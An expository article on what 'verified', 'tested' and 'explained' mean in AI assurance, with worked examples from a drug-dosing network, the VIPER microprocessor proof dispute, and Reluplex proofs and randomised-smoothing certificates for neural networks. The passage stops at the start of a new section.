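# Verification, testing and explanation in claims about AI assurance

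## What "verified", "tested" and "explained" each claim

AI assurance is the work of giving people justified grounds for believing something about an AI system, usually that it is safe or fit for a stated use. Engineers did this for aircraft, railways and medical devices long before those industries used machine learning, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. That vocabulary fits learned systems poorly, because their behaviour comes from training on data and there is no list of rules that an engineer could compare with a requirement. Developers have to offer other evidence, and when they announce it they usually say that they have verified the system, have tested it, or can explain what it does.

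"Verified", "tested" and "explained" are three different claims. Suppose a hospital uses a small neural network (a learned system built from layers of simple arithmetic units) to recommend the daily dose of a drug. The network takes a patient's weight, age and kidney function as numbers and returns a dose in milligrams. The hospital does not allow a daily dose above 40 milligrams for any patient who weighs 50 kilograms or less.

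### One network, three claims

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set. With f for the network, X for the set of inputs and P for the property, the claim is:

for every x in X, P(x, f(x)).

Here X might be every combination of a weight from 30 to 50 kilograms, an age from 18 to 100 and any kidney reading the laboratory can report, while P is the requirement that the dose stay at or below 40 milligrams. Nobody can run the network on all of those combinations, so a verifier, the program that searches for the proof, commonly works on whole ranges. It calculates the lowest and highest value each unit in the first layer could produce, feeds those limits into the next layer, and ends with an upper limit on the dose. If that limit is 38 milligrams, the property holds throughout X. If it is 47, the property may still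 hold, because the limits grow looser from layer to layer and the highest dose the network actually gives could be lower. The verifier then cuts the ranges into smaller pieces and repeats the calculation until every piece passes or it finds a patient whose dose would exceed 40 milligrams.

One such patient, called a counterexample, refutes the claim. A bug in the verifier removes the reason for believing the claim, though the claim may still be true. The verifier therefore needs to be sound, meaning that whatever it declares proved is true of the model it examined. The proof also relies on a trusted computing base, which is everything it assumes to be correct without proving, such as the software that runs the network and the processor's arithmetic. If the hospital's computer rounds numbers differently from the model, the machine may still recommend 41 milligrams, even though the theorem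 holds for the model.

The specification, the precise statement of the property, also limits what the proof guarantees. A network that recommended nothing to anybody would satisfy P. So would one that gave 40 milligrams to a patient whose kidneys could clear less than half of that. If a nurse enters a 45-kilogram patient's weight in pounds, the input is 99, which lies outside X, so the proof gives no protection.

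Testing means running a system on chosen or sampled inputs and recording whether it behaved as required. Suppose the hospital runs the network on 3,000 past records of patients who weighed 50 kilograms or less and finds no dose over the limit. The claim is then a finite list:

P(x₁, f(x₁)) and P(x₂, f(x₂)) and so on, up to P(x₃₀₀₀, f(x₃₀₀₀)).

Only a fault in the record can refute this claim, such as a script that misread the units, a test run on an older version of the network, or a few omitted results. A patient who gets 44 milligrams next month would instead refute the further claim that the network keeps to the limit in general, which most readers of the test report will have inferred. Getting from the list to that general claim requires a premise about how the 3,000 records relate to future patients.

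Testing amounts to a proof only when the possible inputs are few enough to run them all. This is rarely possible for learned systems. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels, for example, can take 256 to the power of 1,800,000 values, a number more than four million digits long. Testers therefore report coverage, a measure of how much of the code, the inputs or the situations of use their tests exercised. One advantage of testing over proof is that it can exercise the actual machine, including its rounding errors. A proof over a set of inputs X predicts the result of every test in X, so a single failure there means that the engineers' model differs from their machine.

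An explanation gives the cause of one output, for example that the network recommended 15 milligrams for this patient because of poor kidney function. This implies the counterfactual that the network would have recommended a different dose had the kidney reading been normal and everything else the same. An engineer can check this by changing the reading to normal, keeping weight and age fixed, and running the network again. If the network still recommends 15 milligrams, that is evidence against the explanation but doesn't disprove it. The network might recommend 15 milligrams for anyone who has poor kidney function or is over 80, so changing only one factor would not change the dose for a patient with both.

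Explanations of a large model's outputs are usually post-hoc, meaning that a separate method or the system itself produces them after the output. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what caused the output. *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (Batarseh, Freeman and Huang, 2021) defines explainability as identifying how a system arrived at its outcomes. An account that merely satisfies the listener does not meet that definition. Even a perfectly faithful explanation does not show whether 15 milligrams was the right dose or how the network will treat the next patient.

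### What the standards mean by the words

Engineers usually use "verified" in a broader sense than the strict one above. The 2015 edition of ISO 9000, the International Organization for Standardization's quality-management vocabulary, defined verification as "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". Electropedia's *verification* (2024), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, has the same wording, with a note that the evidence can come from an inspection, alternative calculations or a review of documents. According to ERA's *Objective evidence*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, ISO's notion of objective evidence covers data from observation, measurement, test or other means. The hospital's 3,000 clean records are therefore an acceptable way to verify the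 dose limit under this definition.

ISO (2026) replaced that edition in May 2026. The final draft of the new edition, ISO's *Quality management*, defines "good practice" as a method "proven to work well", which people have usually tested over time and validated through repeated trials. "Proven" has its ordinary English meaning here, not its mathematical one, even though the document's purpose is to define the profession's terms.

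ISO usually pairs verification with validation, the check that a system meets the needs of its intended use. *Verification (glossary)* in SEBoK, an online reference for systems engineers, describes verification as building the system right and validation as building the correct system. In the hospital example, verification checks whether the system keeps to 40 milligrams, and validation checks whether 40 is a sensible limit for the patients on this ward.

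That distinction is useful, but the field does not keep to it. One entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *attribute validation*, uses ISO's sense of fitness for a specific intended use. The same glossary also includes a definition from the systems-engineering body INCOSE in which validation determines whether a system "satisfies specified requirements", which ISO calls verification. Batarseh and colleagues adopt the INCOSE wording. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) explains in a footnote that machine-learning engineers use "model validation" to mean the frequent evaluation that a development team carries out during training in order to adjust the training. Software engineers mean an independent assessment of whether the finished system serves its users. A team can therefore truthfully report that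 it validated its model even if nobody outside the team has looked at it.

"Verification" is used even more broadly. NIST's entry for *verification* lists eleven definitions, including checking an identity card against its holder, a senior analyst's second review of an entry in a vulnerability database, and ISO's definition. The strict sense, "formal proof of program correctness", also survives in a software standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, according to the manual of the software vendor Squoring.

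For learned systems, people disagree about what evidence justifies the word "verified". *Verification of the learned model*, practical guidance by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson from the University of York, lets developers choose a test-based or a formal approach, but describes only the formal one as providing "irrefutable evidence". Specialists in formal methods, the mathematical specification and checking of systems, apply a stricter standard. They use "verified AI" for systems with strong, ideally provable, assurance of correctness against mathematically stated requirements. The boundary is still slightly blurred, because the field counts some simulation among its methods if a formal specification guides it.

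Batarseh and colleagues conclude that testing includes both verification and validation. They base this on a software-testing board's definition of testing, which covers every activity that shows whether a product meets its requirements and suits its purpose. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a proposal for a standard on AI testing, instead uses evaluation as the general term. Verification and validation are two possible goals of an evaluation, and testing is one of many methods for reaching them.

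*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026), a position paper against making explanation the condition for deployment, uses "verification" most broadly. The term covers a whole regime for governing a deployment, with formal checks, expert validation, institutional review, monitoring, a way for affected people to appeal and a procedure for withdrawing permission. Within this regime, the paper distinguishes formal verifiers such as proof assistants, empirical ones such as clinical trials, and social-normative ones, which are institutional checks on decisions that affect people's rights. It classes test suites as empirical because they are always incomplete.

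The hospital's network, with its 3,000 clean records, counts as verified under ISO's definition and the York guidance, but not to a specialist in formal methods. Konrad and colleagues would want to know who monitors it and how a patient can object, and even a proof of the dose limit would not satisfy them. NIST's approach seems the most useful of these because it separates the goal from the method. "Verified" then means that somebody checked the system against its specification, and the speaker still has to say how. That matters because, as NIST also notes, formal verification of large models is not generally achievable, so for the best-known AI systems "verified" will nearly always refer to something weaker than proof. The terms remain unsettled. When NIST put *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) out for comment in August 2026, the first thing it asked about was how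 people define and use testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

The word "verify" is ambiguous in the name of Singapore's AI Verify, which two of the country's regulators launched in May 2022 as a testing framework with a software toolkit. According to the chronology in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, they consulted companies including Google, Microsoft and Singapore Airlines, made the code public in June 2023, and extended the framework to generative AI in May 2025. AI Verify Foundation's *How it works* describes the technical part as black-box testing: the toolkit loads a model, runs it on data and examines the output, without analysing the model's internals. The report also includes process checks on how the company built and manages the system. Neither part involves proof, so the claim in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) that the toolkit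 "verifies claimed performance" is correct in ISO's sense but wrong in the formal one. The government's launch announcement, MDDI's *Singapore launches world's first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency*, says that developers test their own systems and that the framework "validates" their claims about "verified performance". It also warns that a system that has gone through the tests may still carry risks or biases and should not be assumed to be completely safe.

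### What a clean run of tests can support

Tests can support a general claim if the claim is about a rate. Suppose each use of the dosing network has the same unknown probability p of breaking the limit, and suppose n trials are independent of one another. The probability that all n pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Now look for the largest p that would still leave a clean run reasonably likely, taking "reasonably" to mean at least 5%:

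(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. The rule slightly overestimates this upper limit, giving 30% for ten trials where the exact figure is 26%, but the difference is negligible by a few hundred trials.

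With no failures in 3,000 records, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or one in a thousand. If a group of hospitals uses the network on 20,000 such patients a year, the evidence is compatible with 20 overdoses a year. Lowering the bound to one in a million would require three million trials without a failure. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 4.7/3,000. The 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were above one in a thousand, 3,000 trials without a failure would occur less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that this particular network's failure rate is below one in a thousand.

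The bound holds only if the trials resemble use, which the arithmetic cannot check. If the 3,000 records come from an adult ward and the hospital then installs the network in paediatrics, the bound does not apply to the children. The trials must also be independent, and that condition is easy to break. If the records come from 300 patients with ten visits each, and the network treats each patient much the same every time, the effective number of trials is nearer to 300 and the bound nearer to 1%. A team that retrains the network after every failure and reruns the same records until none fail has no bound, because it has fitted the network to the test. In its outline, NIST lists the need for samples that allow for generalization as one of the problems of AI evaluation. It adds that results are time-bound, since a system and its surroundings can both change.

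A failure rate is also an average. A failure that occurs once in ten million ordinary uses hardly matters for a dosing tool, but it may matter a great deal for a system that faces attackers, who will look for the input that causes it and use it repeatedly. Unlike random sampling of any size, a proof covers the worst case in the set of inputs it applies to.

### From evidence to a safety case

Neither the proof nor the 3,000 records establishes that the hospital may use the network. Safety engineers establish that with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Its claim is what the hospital wants to assert, for instance that the network is acceptably safe for recommending doses to adults on general wards when a pharmacist approves each one. Its evidence is the proofs, test results, inspections and records. Its argument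 connects the evidence to the claim, and press releases tend to omit it.

In the example, the argument would break the claim into four smaller ones. The first is that the dose never exceeds 40 milligrams for light patients, which the proof supports. The second is that the weights reaching the network are in kilograms and in range. The proof assumed this, so the hospital needs a check on the input form and a test of that check. The third is that doses below the limit are medically suitable. Nobody has a formal specification for this, so the evidence is a comparison with doctors' decisions, plus a reason to think that last year's patients resemble next year's. The fourth is that the pharmacist notices bad recommendations. A faithful explanation beside each dose might help with that, but only a trial with pharmacists would show whether it does.

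When the case is laid out like this, a critic can produce a counterexample to the claim, find a fault in the evidence, or accept both the claim's wording and the evidence but deny that the evidence supports the claim. The last objection is often the most damaging for learned systems. Ashmore and colleagues ask for evidence thorough enough to enable "compelling assurance cases", a broader term for the same kind of document, and add in the York guidance that verification results should relate to the context of use. In their example of a self-driving car, robustness to changes in image contrast means less than robustness to changes in the weather. A developer could rigorously prove the first without showing much about how the car performs in fog.

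### Two professions, one word

Much of the loose talk about "verified" AI is honest, because people don't share clear definitions of the terms. In *AI Assurance Taxonomies*, Houghton and King (2024) surveyed 1,347 business leaders and managers in the United Kingdom. Half thought that "audit", "assessment" and "assurance" had different meanings. Some placed testing before a product's release and audit after it, while one regarded an audit as a third-party test. Asked what kept them from understanding the terminology, 26% cited a lack of clear definitions, and only 6% saw no barrier. When a quality manager writes that the dosing network is verified and a logician objects, neither is being dishonest. The manager has the evidence that the word requires in quality management and can produce it on request. AI Verify is honest too, even if its name is open to objection, because its makers describe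 the tests and disclaim any guarantee.

A speaker overclaims when the evidence doesn't meet any established sense of a word such as "verified", or when they rely on the audience to hear a stronger sense than the evidence supports. Replacing the word with the claim's logical form usually exposes the problem. "We verified the network" becomes "we ran 3,000 records and saw no dose over 40 milligrams", and an honest speaker will accept the change. Broad definitions make this replacement harder. Batarseh and colleagues, for example, define AI assurance as a process ensuring that outcomes are valid, verified, trustworthy, explainable to a layman, ethical, unbiased and fair, among other things. A vendor with evidence for only one of these can call the product "assured" and let the buyer assume the others.

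The change can also happen in stages, without anyone deciding to mislead. An engineer reports that the dose limit is verified, meaning for the 3,000 records checked. A product manager shortens this to "verified dosing", and in the brochure it becomes "verified safe". The claim now covers safety as a whole for every patient, but the evidence covers only the dose limit in those 3,000 records.

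## The VIPER chip and the dispute over "proved correct"

In the 1980s, claims about a British microprocessor called VIPER grew in much the same way. The chip's designers wrote a mathematical specification of what it should do and partly proved that the circuit met it. Advertisements then presented the proof as complete, and in 1991 a company that had invested in the technology sued the Ministry of Defence. VIPER was far easier to prove correct than a learned system, because engineers had designed its circuit to a written requirement.

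VIPER stands for Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability. John Cullyer, John Kershaw and Clive Pygott designed the chip at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a Ministry of Defence laboratory in Malvern, for uses such as aircraft controls and nuclear reactors, where a fault could kill people. Kershaw (1987), in *The VIPER Microprocessor*, estimated that an exhaustive test of even the simplest microprocessor would take billions of years. The team therefore kept the design small enough to reason about. VIPER needed fewer gates than the Z80, a processor common in home computers at the time, and it could not multiply or divide. It had no interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause its task to respond to a device. When a sum unexpectedly grew too large for its 32 bits, VIPER stopped and signalled an error instead of setting a flag and carrying on, as an ordinary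 processor would.

Cullyer and Pygott wrote in 1987 that they had used formal methods to prove that the gate-level designs conformed to the top-level specification. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie notes in *Knowing Machines* (1996) that their paper also made clear that part of the proof was unfinished. This qualification did not reach customers. A 1988 advertisement offered the first commercially available microprocessor with "a proof that the chip conforms to" its specification. *New Scientist* had called VIPER "the mathematically perfect chip", and *Electronics Weekly* called it failsafe. RSRE's director, Nigel Hughes, spoke of "a proven correct design", according to an *Independent* article reprinted in RISKS Digest (1991).

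### Four descriptions and the links between them

NASA commissioned Computational Logic, a verification firm in Austin, Texas, to review the work. Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, examined the claim by following it down through the designers' four descriptions of the chip. The most abstract is a function that carries out one instruction:

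NEXT(ram, p, a, x, y, b, stop) → (ram, p, a, x, y, b, stop)

Here ram is the memory; p holds the address of the next instruction; a, x and y are registers for the numbers in use; b is a single bit that stores, for example, the result of a comparison; and stop records whether the processor has halted. The second description, the major-state machine, splits each instruction into phases such as fetching it and doing the arithmetic. The third, the block model, shows the chip's main units, including its arithmetic unit, with a drawing of how they connect. The fourth lists the gates and their wiring. If each description provably implements the one above it, the gates implement NEXT.

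Only the link between NEXT and the major-state machine ever received a finished, machine-checked proof. Cullyer first proved it by hand in three weeks. RSRE then engaged Avra Cohn at the University of Cambridge to redo the proof in HOL, a program that builds proofs from elementary inferences under a user's guidance. The work took her six months and more than a million inferences. She found that the major-state description was wrong, so the equivalence Cullyer thought he had proved did not hold. Among other errors, the description applied the check for illegal instructions to the previous instruction instead of the one the processor had just fetched. Cohn corrected the description and finished the proof. However, as she explained in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989), both descriptions used the same expression for the arithmetic unit, so the proof never had to evaluate it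 and would have succeeded even if the chip could not add.

Cohn next tried to prove directly that the block model implements NEXT. She turned the designers' drawing and notes into a formal description, then derived what each kind of instruction does to the registers. She still had to show that these results match NEXT's. For an addition, NEXT first copies each number's sign bit into an extra 33rd place, adds the two numbers, and keeps the lowest 32 bits of the sum. The block model adds the 32-bit numbers without the extra bit and also keeps the lowest 32 bits. The two answers agree because a 1 in the extra place is worth 2³², and adding a multiple of 2³² cannot change the 32 bits below it. But HOL then had no library of theorems about bit strings from which to derive even this, and other comparisons were much less clear. By May 1988, after more than seven million inferences, Cohn judged that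 the remaining work would take more effort than its research interest justified. She gave her results to the designers, who read through them and saw no obvious errors.

Pygott had checked the last link, from blocks to gates, by a kind of simulation called intelligent exhaustion. It runs the circuit and its block description side by side on input patterns with some values left as "unknown". For example, a gate with 32 inputs might output 1 only when all of them are 1. Testing every combination would take about 4.3 billion trials. But a single 0 makes the output 0 whatever the other inputs are, so 32 patterns with one 0 and 31 unknowns, plus one pattern of all 1s, cover every case.

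RSRE ran more than 6,000 such patterns on VIPER and found design errors that Pygott thought ordinary simulation would almost certainly have missed. Nobody proved that these patterns covered every case, so the simulation was not a proof. The method is also impractical for adders, where the final carry can depend on every digit. The number of patterns grows in proportion to 2ⁿ⁺² for n-bit numbers, which is about 17 billion for 32 bits. RSRE therefore checked the arithmetic unit as eight separate 4-bit slices and relied on conventional engineering argument for the circuitry that joined them.

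The chain had another break in the middle, because the block model existed in one language for Pygott's simulations and another for Cohn's proofs, and RSRE had translated between them by hand. NEXT also left out some of the safety features. It did not cover resetting the chip or the time-out that stops the chip when the memory fails to respond, so even a complete chain of proofs would not have verified them.

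Brock and Hunt concluded that VIPER "has not been formally verified". They accepted that RSRE had verified it in the traditional engineering sense, by extensive simulation and informal checking, and that the team had specified its behaviour more thoroughly than traditional engineering would allow. Brock and Hunt had some interest in the dispute because their firm had its own verified processor, the FM8502, which they present throughout as the better model. But Cohn, whose work RSRE had paid for, had already reached much the same conclusion. She wrote that a brochure's claim that the gate-level design "has been proven" could be called false.

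### What a proof about a chip can reach

Cohn also argued that some of the claims could not have been true however much work anyone did. Designers can write down their intentions in a formal specification, but nobody can check the writing against the thoughts in their minds. A chip is a physical object that people can observe and measure, but any description of it leaves something out. A proof connects the specification to the description of the chip, but it cannot show whether the specification captures what the designers wanted or whether the description matches the silicon.

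Cohn found errors in VIPER's specifications, where they differed from what the designers had intended, but these errors did not appear in the chips. The manufacturers had already begun building the chips when her work started, apparently from different documents. That was lucky for VIPER's users, but if a mistake in the specification need not show up in the chip, a correct specification is weaker evidence that the chip is correct. Cohn also made an error herself when turning the block drawing into logic. She swapped the names of two lines, and then derived plausible-looking results from the faulty description. HOL could not detect the mistake, since every inference was valid. She noticed it much later, during an unsystematic inspection.

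She wanted people to qualify the word "verified" when they used it. A chip might be described as "verified at the major-state level", for instance, with a list of the behaviours that the specification omits and the conditions that the proof assumes. She also guessed, while disclaiming expertise in reliability, that this abstract kind of correctness contributed little to the safety of a real system compared with its operators and mechanical parts.

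The philosopher James Fetzer had made the general argument a year before Cohn's paper, in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He held that proof can establish conclusions about an abstract machine, but that people can learn what a physical machine will do only from experience. VIPER's designers did not dispute this. Kershaw had written in 1987 that "proof" has no meaning for an object that may wear out. In his foreword to the NASA review, he cited Fetzer and agreed that nobody could strictly claim a proof of a physical device. He said his team had therefore put almost as much effort into guarding against breakdown as into the correctness of the design. A later version of the chip could run in pairs, each checking the other, and RSRE was paying for a second, independent gate-level design in case the design software or the factory introduced a fault.

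In the foreword, Kershaw also answered some of the criticism of the simulations. He believed that intelligent exhaustion could reject a correct circuit but should never accept a wrong one. He admitted that the method depended too much on human diligence, and reported that RSRE had replaced it. In August 1989 a new tool, NODEN, confirmed the gate-level design of the later version, except for some comparison circuits that had too many inputs to analyse. Kershaw conceded that the proof of the upper links was incomplete for arithmetic, but said that informal argument, simulation and tests of actual chips still made the team confident.

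That is a reasonable engineering position, but it is weaker than the one he had published. He wrote in his 1987 report that formal algebraic techniques had shown that the design implies the top-level specification. Fetzer's point does not excuse this claim, because the claim is about the design, not the physical chip. It could in principle have been proved, but RSRE did not have a proof.

### The lawsuit

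Charter Technologies, a small firm in Worcester, signed a contract with the Ministry of Defence in 1988 to sell and support VIPER's software tools. Cohn delivered her critical report to RSRE that May, but Charter said it did not see the report until mid-1989. *Computer Weekly* reported this in July 1990, and Windley (1990) circulated the article among HOL's users in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*. By then the chip's first commercial user, an Australian company building controls for railway crossings, was threatening to sue both Charter and the ministry. The newspaper had also obtained a draft of the NASA review. Cullyer, who had since left RSRE for a university chair, had marked on the draft that he agreed with its conclusions.

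Charter issued its writ in January 1991, alleging negligent misrepresentation. It said that the design had not been proven and that the firm had wasted money and staff time relying on the claim. The ministry denied this. In May a defence minister, Kenneth Carlisle, told Parliament that there was "debate among theoreticians" about how far VIPER could be said to be proved, and that nobody had found an error in the design (Hansard 1991). MacKenzie agrees that no bug had been found in the chips, but the absence of bugs did not answer Charter's complaint that the proof was missing.

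No court ruled on the question because Charter ran out of money. The ministry had required Charter to put up £75,000 as security for legal costs, and the company stopped trading on 2 May 1991 and dropped the case. Its managing director blamed the losses on VIPER and the ministry's refusal to extend unrelated contracts. VIPER had sold badly partly because it was slow and customers preferred familiar processors whose bugs they already knew. A court that found the claim of proof false would therefore still have had to work out how much of Charter's loss the claim had caused.

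### Two meanings of proof

MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, read the affair as evidence of a fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means. He and two colleagues had predicted in 1987 that a court would one day have to decide the question. *Proof and the computer* (MacKenzie, 1996) distinguishes two conceptions of proof. A formal proof is a sequence of formulas in which each is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a mechanical rule, and its authority comes from logic. A rigorous argument is the kind that mathematicians publish and referee. After the lawsuit collapsed, Martyn Thomas, who ran the software company Praxis, defended VIPER by appealing to the second conception. He argued that if only formal proofs count, most of mathematics is unproven.

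Computer scientists had disputed this before. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by explaining it to one another, reworking its proof and using it. They said proofs about programs are so long and dull that nobody reads them, so they never earn that trust. One critic replied that a general election does not decide whether a theorem is correct. Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of mathematical methods in programming, called the paper "a political pamphlet from the middle ages", though he too found long formal proofs unconvincing and wanted short ones that people could understand.

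The VIPER case supports each side on a different point. Cullyer's hand proof was readable, but it took a million mechanical steps that nobody would want to read to expose the error beneath it. However, a person looking over the description caught Cohn's swapped lines. Machines seem better at checking inferences, while people seem better at noticing that the inferences are about the wrong thing. Cohn proposed that researchers agree on a common format so that one group's program could check another's proofs. This would do some of the checking that De Millo's colleagues did in the corridor, and the idea is now familiar in machine-checked software proofs.

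Thomas's defence fails for VIPER even if one accepts his broader meaning. A referee at a mathematics journal would send back a proof by cases that gave no reason to think the cases were complete, or one that stopped before comparing the two sides of the equation. The ministry itself took the stricter view. Its interim standard for safety-critical software, issued in April 1991 while Charter's writ was pending, distinguishes formal proof from rigorous argument and does not accept rigorous argument as a substitute.

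MacKenzie expected that such rules would only shift the argument to the laws of logic that a proof relies on. Some mathematicians, for example, refuse to accept that a thing exists merely because its non-existence would lead to a contradiction, and HOL allows that kind of reasoning. He knew of no computer proof that anyone had challenged on those grounds, and the VIPER dispute gives little reason to expect such a challenge. The critics in that dispute objected to wrong descriptions and unfinished work, not to HOL's rules of inference.

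## Proofs about an aircraft collision-avoidance network

VIPER's engineers never finished their proof, even though they had designed every gate to a written requirement. In 2017 five researchers at Stanford University completed 130 proofs about a learned system, a family of small neural networks that advise an unmanned aircraft how to avoid other aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett et al., 2017) describes the verifier they built for these proofs. Its successors are far faster, and researchers still compare them on the same networks.

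### From a table to 45 networks

Large commercial aircraft must carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. Engineers have been working on a replacement, ACAS X. Its version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, advises horizontal turns. The designers of ACAS Xu stored the best advice for each situation in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concern that the table might not fit in the memory of certified avionics. Researchers therefore trained an early prototype set of neural networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes.

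A table has a finite number of entries, but a network also gives advice for every situation in between. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered such testing insufficient for a network, because it could still give wrong advice in a situation between any two tested ones.

There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds). Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, called the intruder, the intruder's relative heading, and the speed of each aircraft. It returns a score for each of five pieces of advice, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. The advice can be "clear of conflict", a weak turn to the left or right at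 1.5 degrees a second, or a strong turn either way at 3 degrees a second. Each network has 300 units in six layers between its inputs and outputs. Each unit adds up weighted numbers from the layer before and applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

The researchers wrote ten properties for these networks. The third reads:

if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

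then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

Here ρ is the distance in feet, θ the direction of the intruder and ψ its relative heading, both in radians, and the two speeds are in feet per second. The property is that if a fast intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying almost directly towards a fast aircraft, the network must not advise that there is no conflict. Reluplex proved this for 42 networks in just under eight hours. The researchers did not require it of the other three, which apply when the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least another minute.

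The researchers ran 171 Reluplex queries across all ten properties. Reluplex returned 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples, and timed out on five queries. All but one of the counterexamples were to the second property, which says that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. The researchers then decided that the property was wrong and the networks' behaviour was acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice.

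The remaining counterexample was a real fault. If a network had just advised a weak left turn and there was plenty of vertical separation, it was supposed to either repeat that advice or declare the aircraft clear. Reluplex found a situation in which the network did neither and its output differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already shown a discrepancy there, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. Retraining changes the weights, so any earlier proof about that network would not apply to the retrained network.

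### A network small enough to prove by hand

The method is easier to follow on a network with two inputs and two units:

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

If a is 0.9 and b is 0.2, the first unit gives 0.7, the second gives 0, and y is 0.7. Suppose the property is that y never exceeds 1.5 when a and b are both between 0 and 1.

If a tester tried 1,000 random pairs, all of them would pass. They would probably also pass if the limit were 0.99, even though that property is false, since a = 1 and b = 0 give y = 1. On average, only one random pair in 10,000 gives a y above 0.99, so 1,000 tests would miss every violation about 90% of the time.

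A verifier can start with interval bounds, which are calculated on whole ranges, as in the dosing example. Both a − b and b − a lie between −1 and 1. After ReLU, each unit lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is above 1.5, the bound is inconclusive. It is loose because it lets both units reach 1 together, which would require a to exceed b and b to exceed a. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a similar example in which interval bounds are twice as wide as the true range.

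The verifier can split the problem into two cases. If a ≥ b, the second unit outputs 0 and y = a − b, which is at most 1. If a < b, the first unit outputs 0 and y = b − a, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1 and the property holds.

Newer verifiers can often avoid the split by carrying formulas through the network instead of plain ranges. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line ½(x + 1). Replacing both units with their lines gives

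y ≤ ½(a − b + 1) + ½(b − a + 1) = 1

because a and b cancel out. This method, known as linear bound propagation, is sound but incomplete. In a deeper network the gaps between the lines and the true functions add up, and the method may have to answer "unknown". The verifier then goes back to splitting, a procedure called branch-and-bound. With unlimited time it would always reach an answer.

### Why the splits multiply

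Each ReLU unit whose input could be positive or negative doubles the number of possible cases, so n such units give up to 2ⁿ cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units, so it could have up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Katz and colleagues proved that the general verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method can avoid this kind of growth on every network.

Many of the cases never arise, however. In the toy network, two units would give four combinations, but they cannot both be positive. Reluplex takes advantage of this by delaying its splits. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities, and treats each unit's input and output as separate variables whose values may be temporarily inconsistent. It repairs the inconsistencies one at a time and splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. Often, after it had split on about a tenth of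 the units, the bounds determined which case applied to each of the others.

The researchers tested five general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems, allowing four hours per problem. The best of them solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. Even so, Reluplex needed more than four and a half days and 1.5 million splits to prove the first of the ten properties for 41 networks, and it ran out of time on the other four.

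### "Certified" by sampling

For networks too large to split into cases, developers can use a guarantee that rests partly on sampling. Randomised smoothing turns an image classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an image x, g makes many copies of it, adds random noise to every pixel, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let p be the probability that f gives the leading answer on a noisy copy. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if p is above one half, g gives the same answer for every image within a distance

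R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of x. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a fraction p of a bell curve lies. It is 0 for p = 0.5, 1.28 for p = 0.9 and 3.09 for p = 0.999.

The noisy copies form a round cloud centred on x, and f gives some answer other than the leading one on a fraction 1 − p of it. An attacker who alters the image moves the whole cloud, and does the most damage if all those other answers lie beyond a flat boundary directly across the cloud's path. That boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) from the centre, so the leading answer keeps its majority until the cloud has moved that far, when half of it is past the boundary.

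Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so developers estimate it. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and f classifies all 3,000 noisy copies as "stop sign". By the rule of three, p is at least 0.999 at 95% confidence, so R = 0.25 × 3.09 ≈ 0.77. An attacker could concentrate a change of size R on one or two pixels. If the change were spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, it would alter each value by about 0.002, which is about half of one of the 256 brightness levels.

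"Certified" here means backed by both a theorem and a test. The test is better than most because the developers generate the noise themselves, so they know the samples are independent and come from the right distribution. It can still be wrong by chance, and at 95% confidence, as many as one certificate in twenty could be false. Raising the confidence to 99.9% only lowers R to 0.71 in this example. A more practical danger is that a company could certify g, which has to run f many times for every image, and then ship f because it is faster. The certificate covers only g, so the company would have no guarantee for f.

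### How far verifiers reach now

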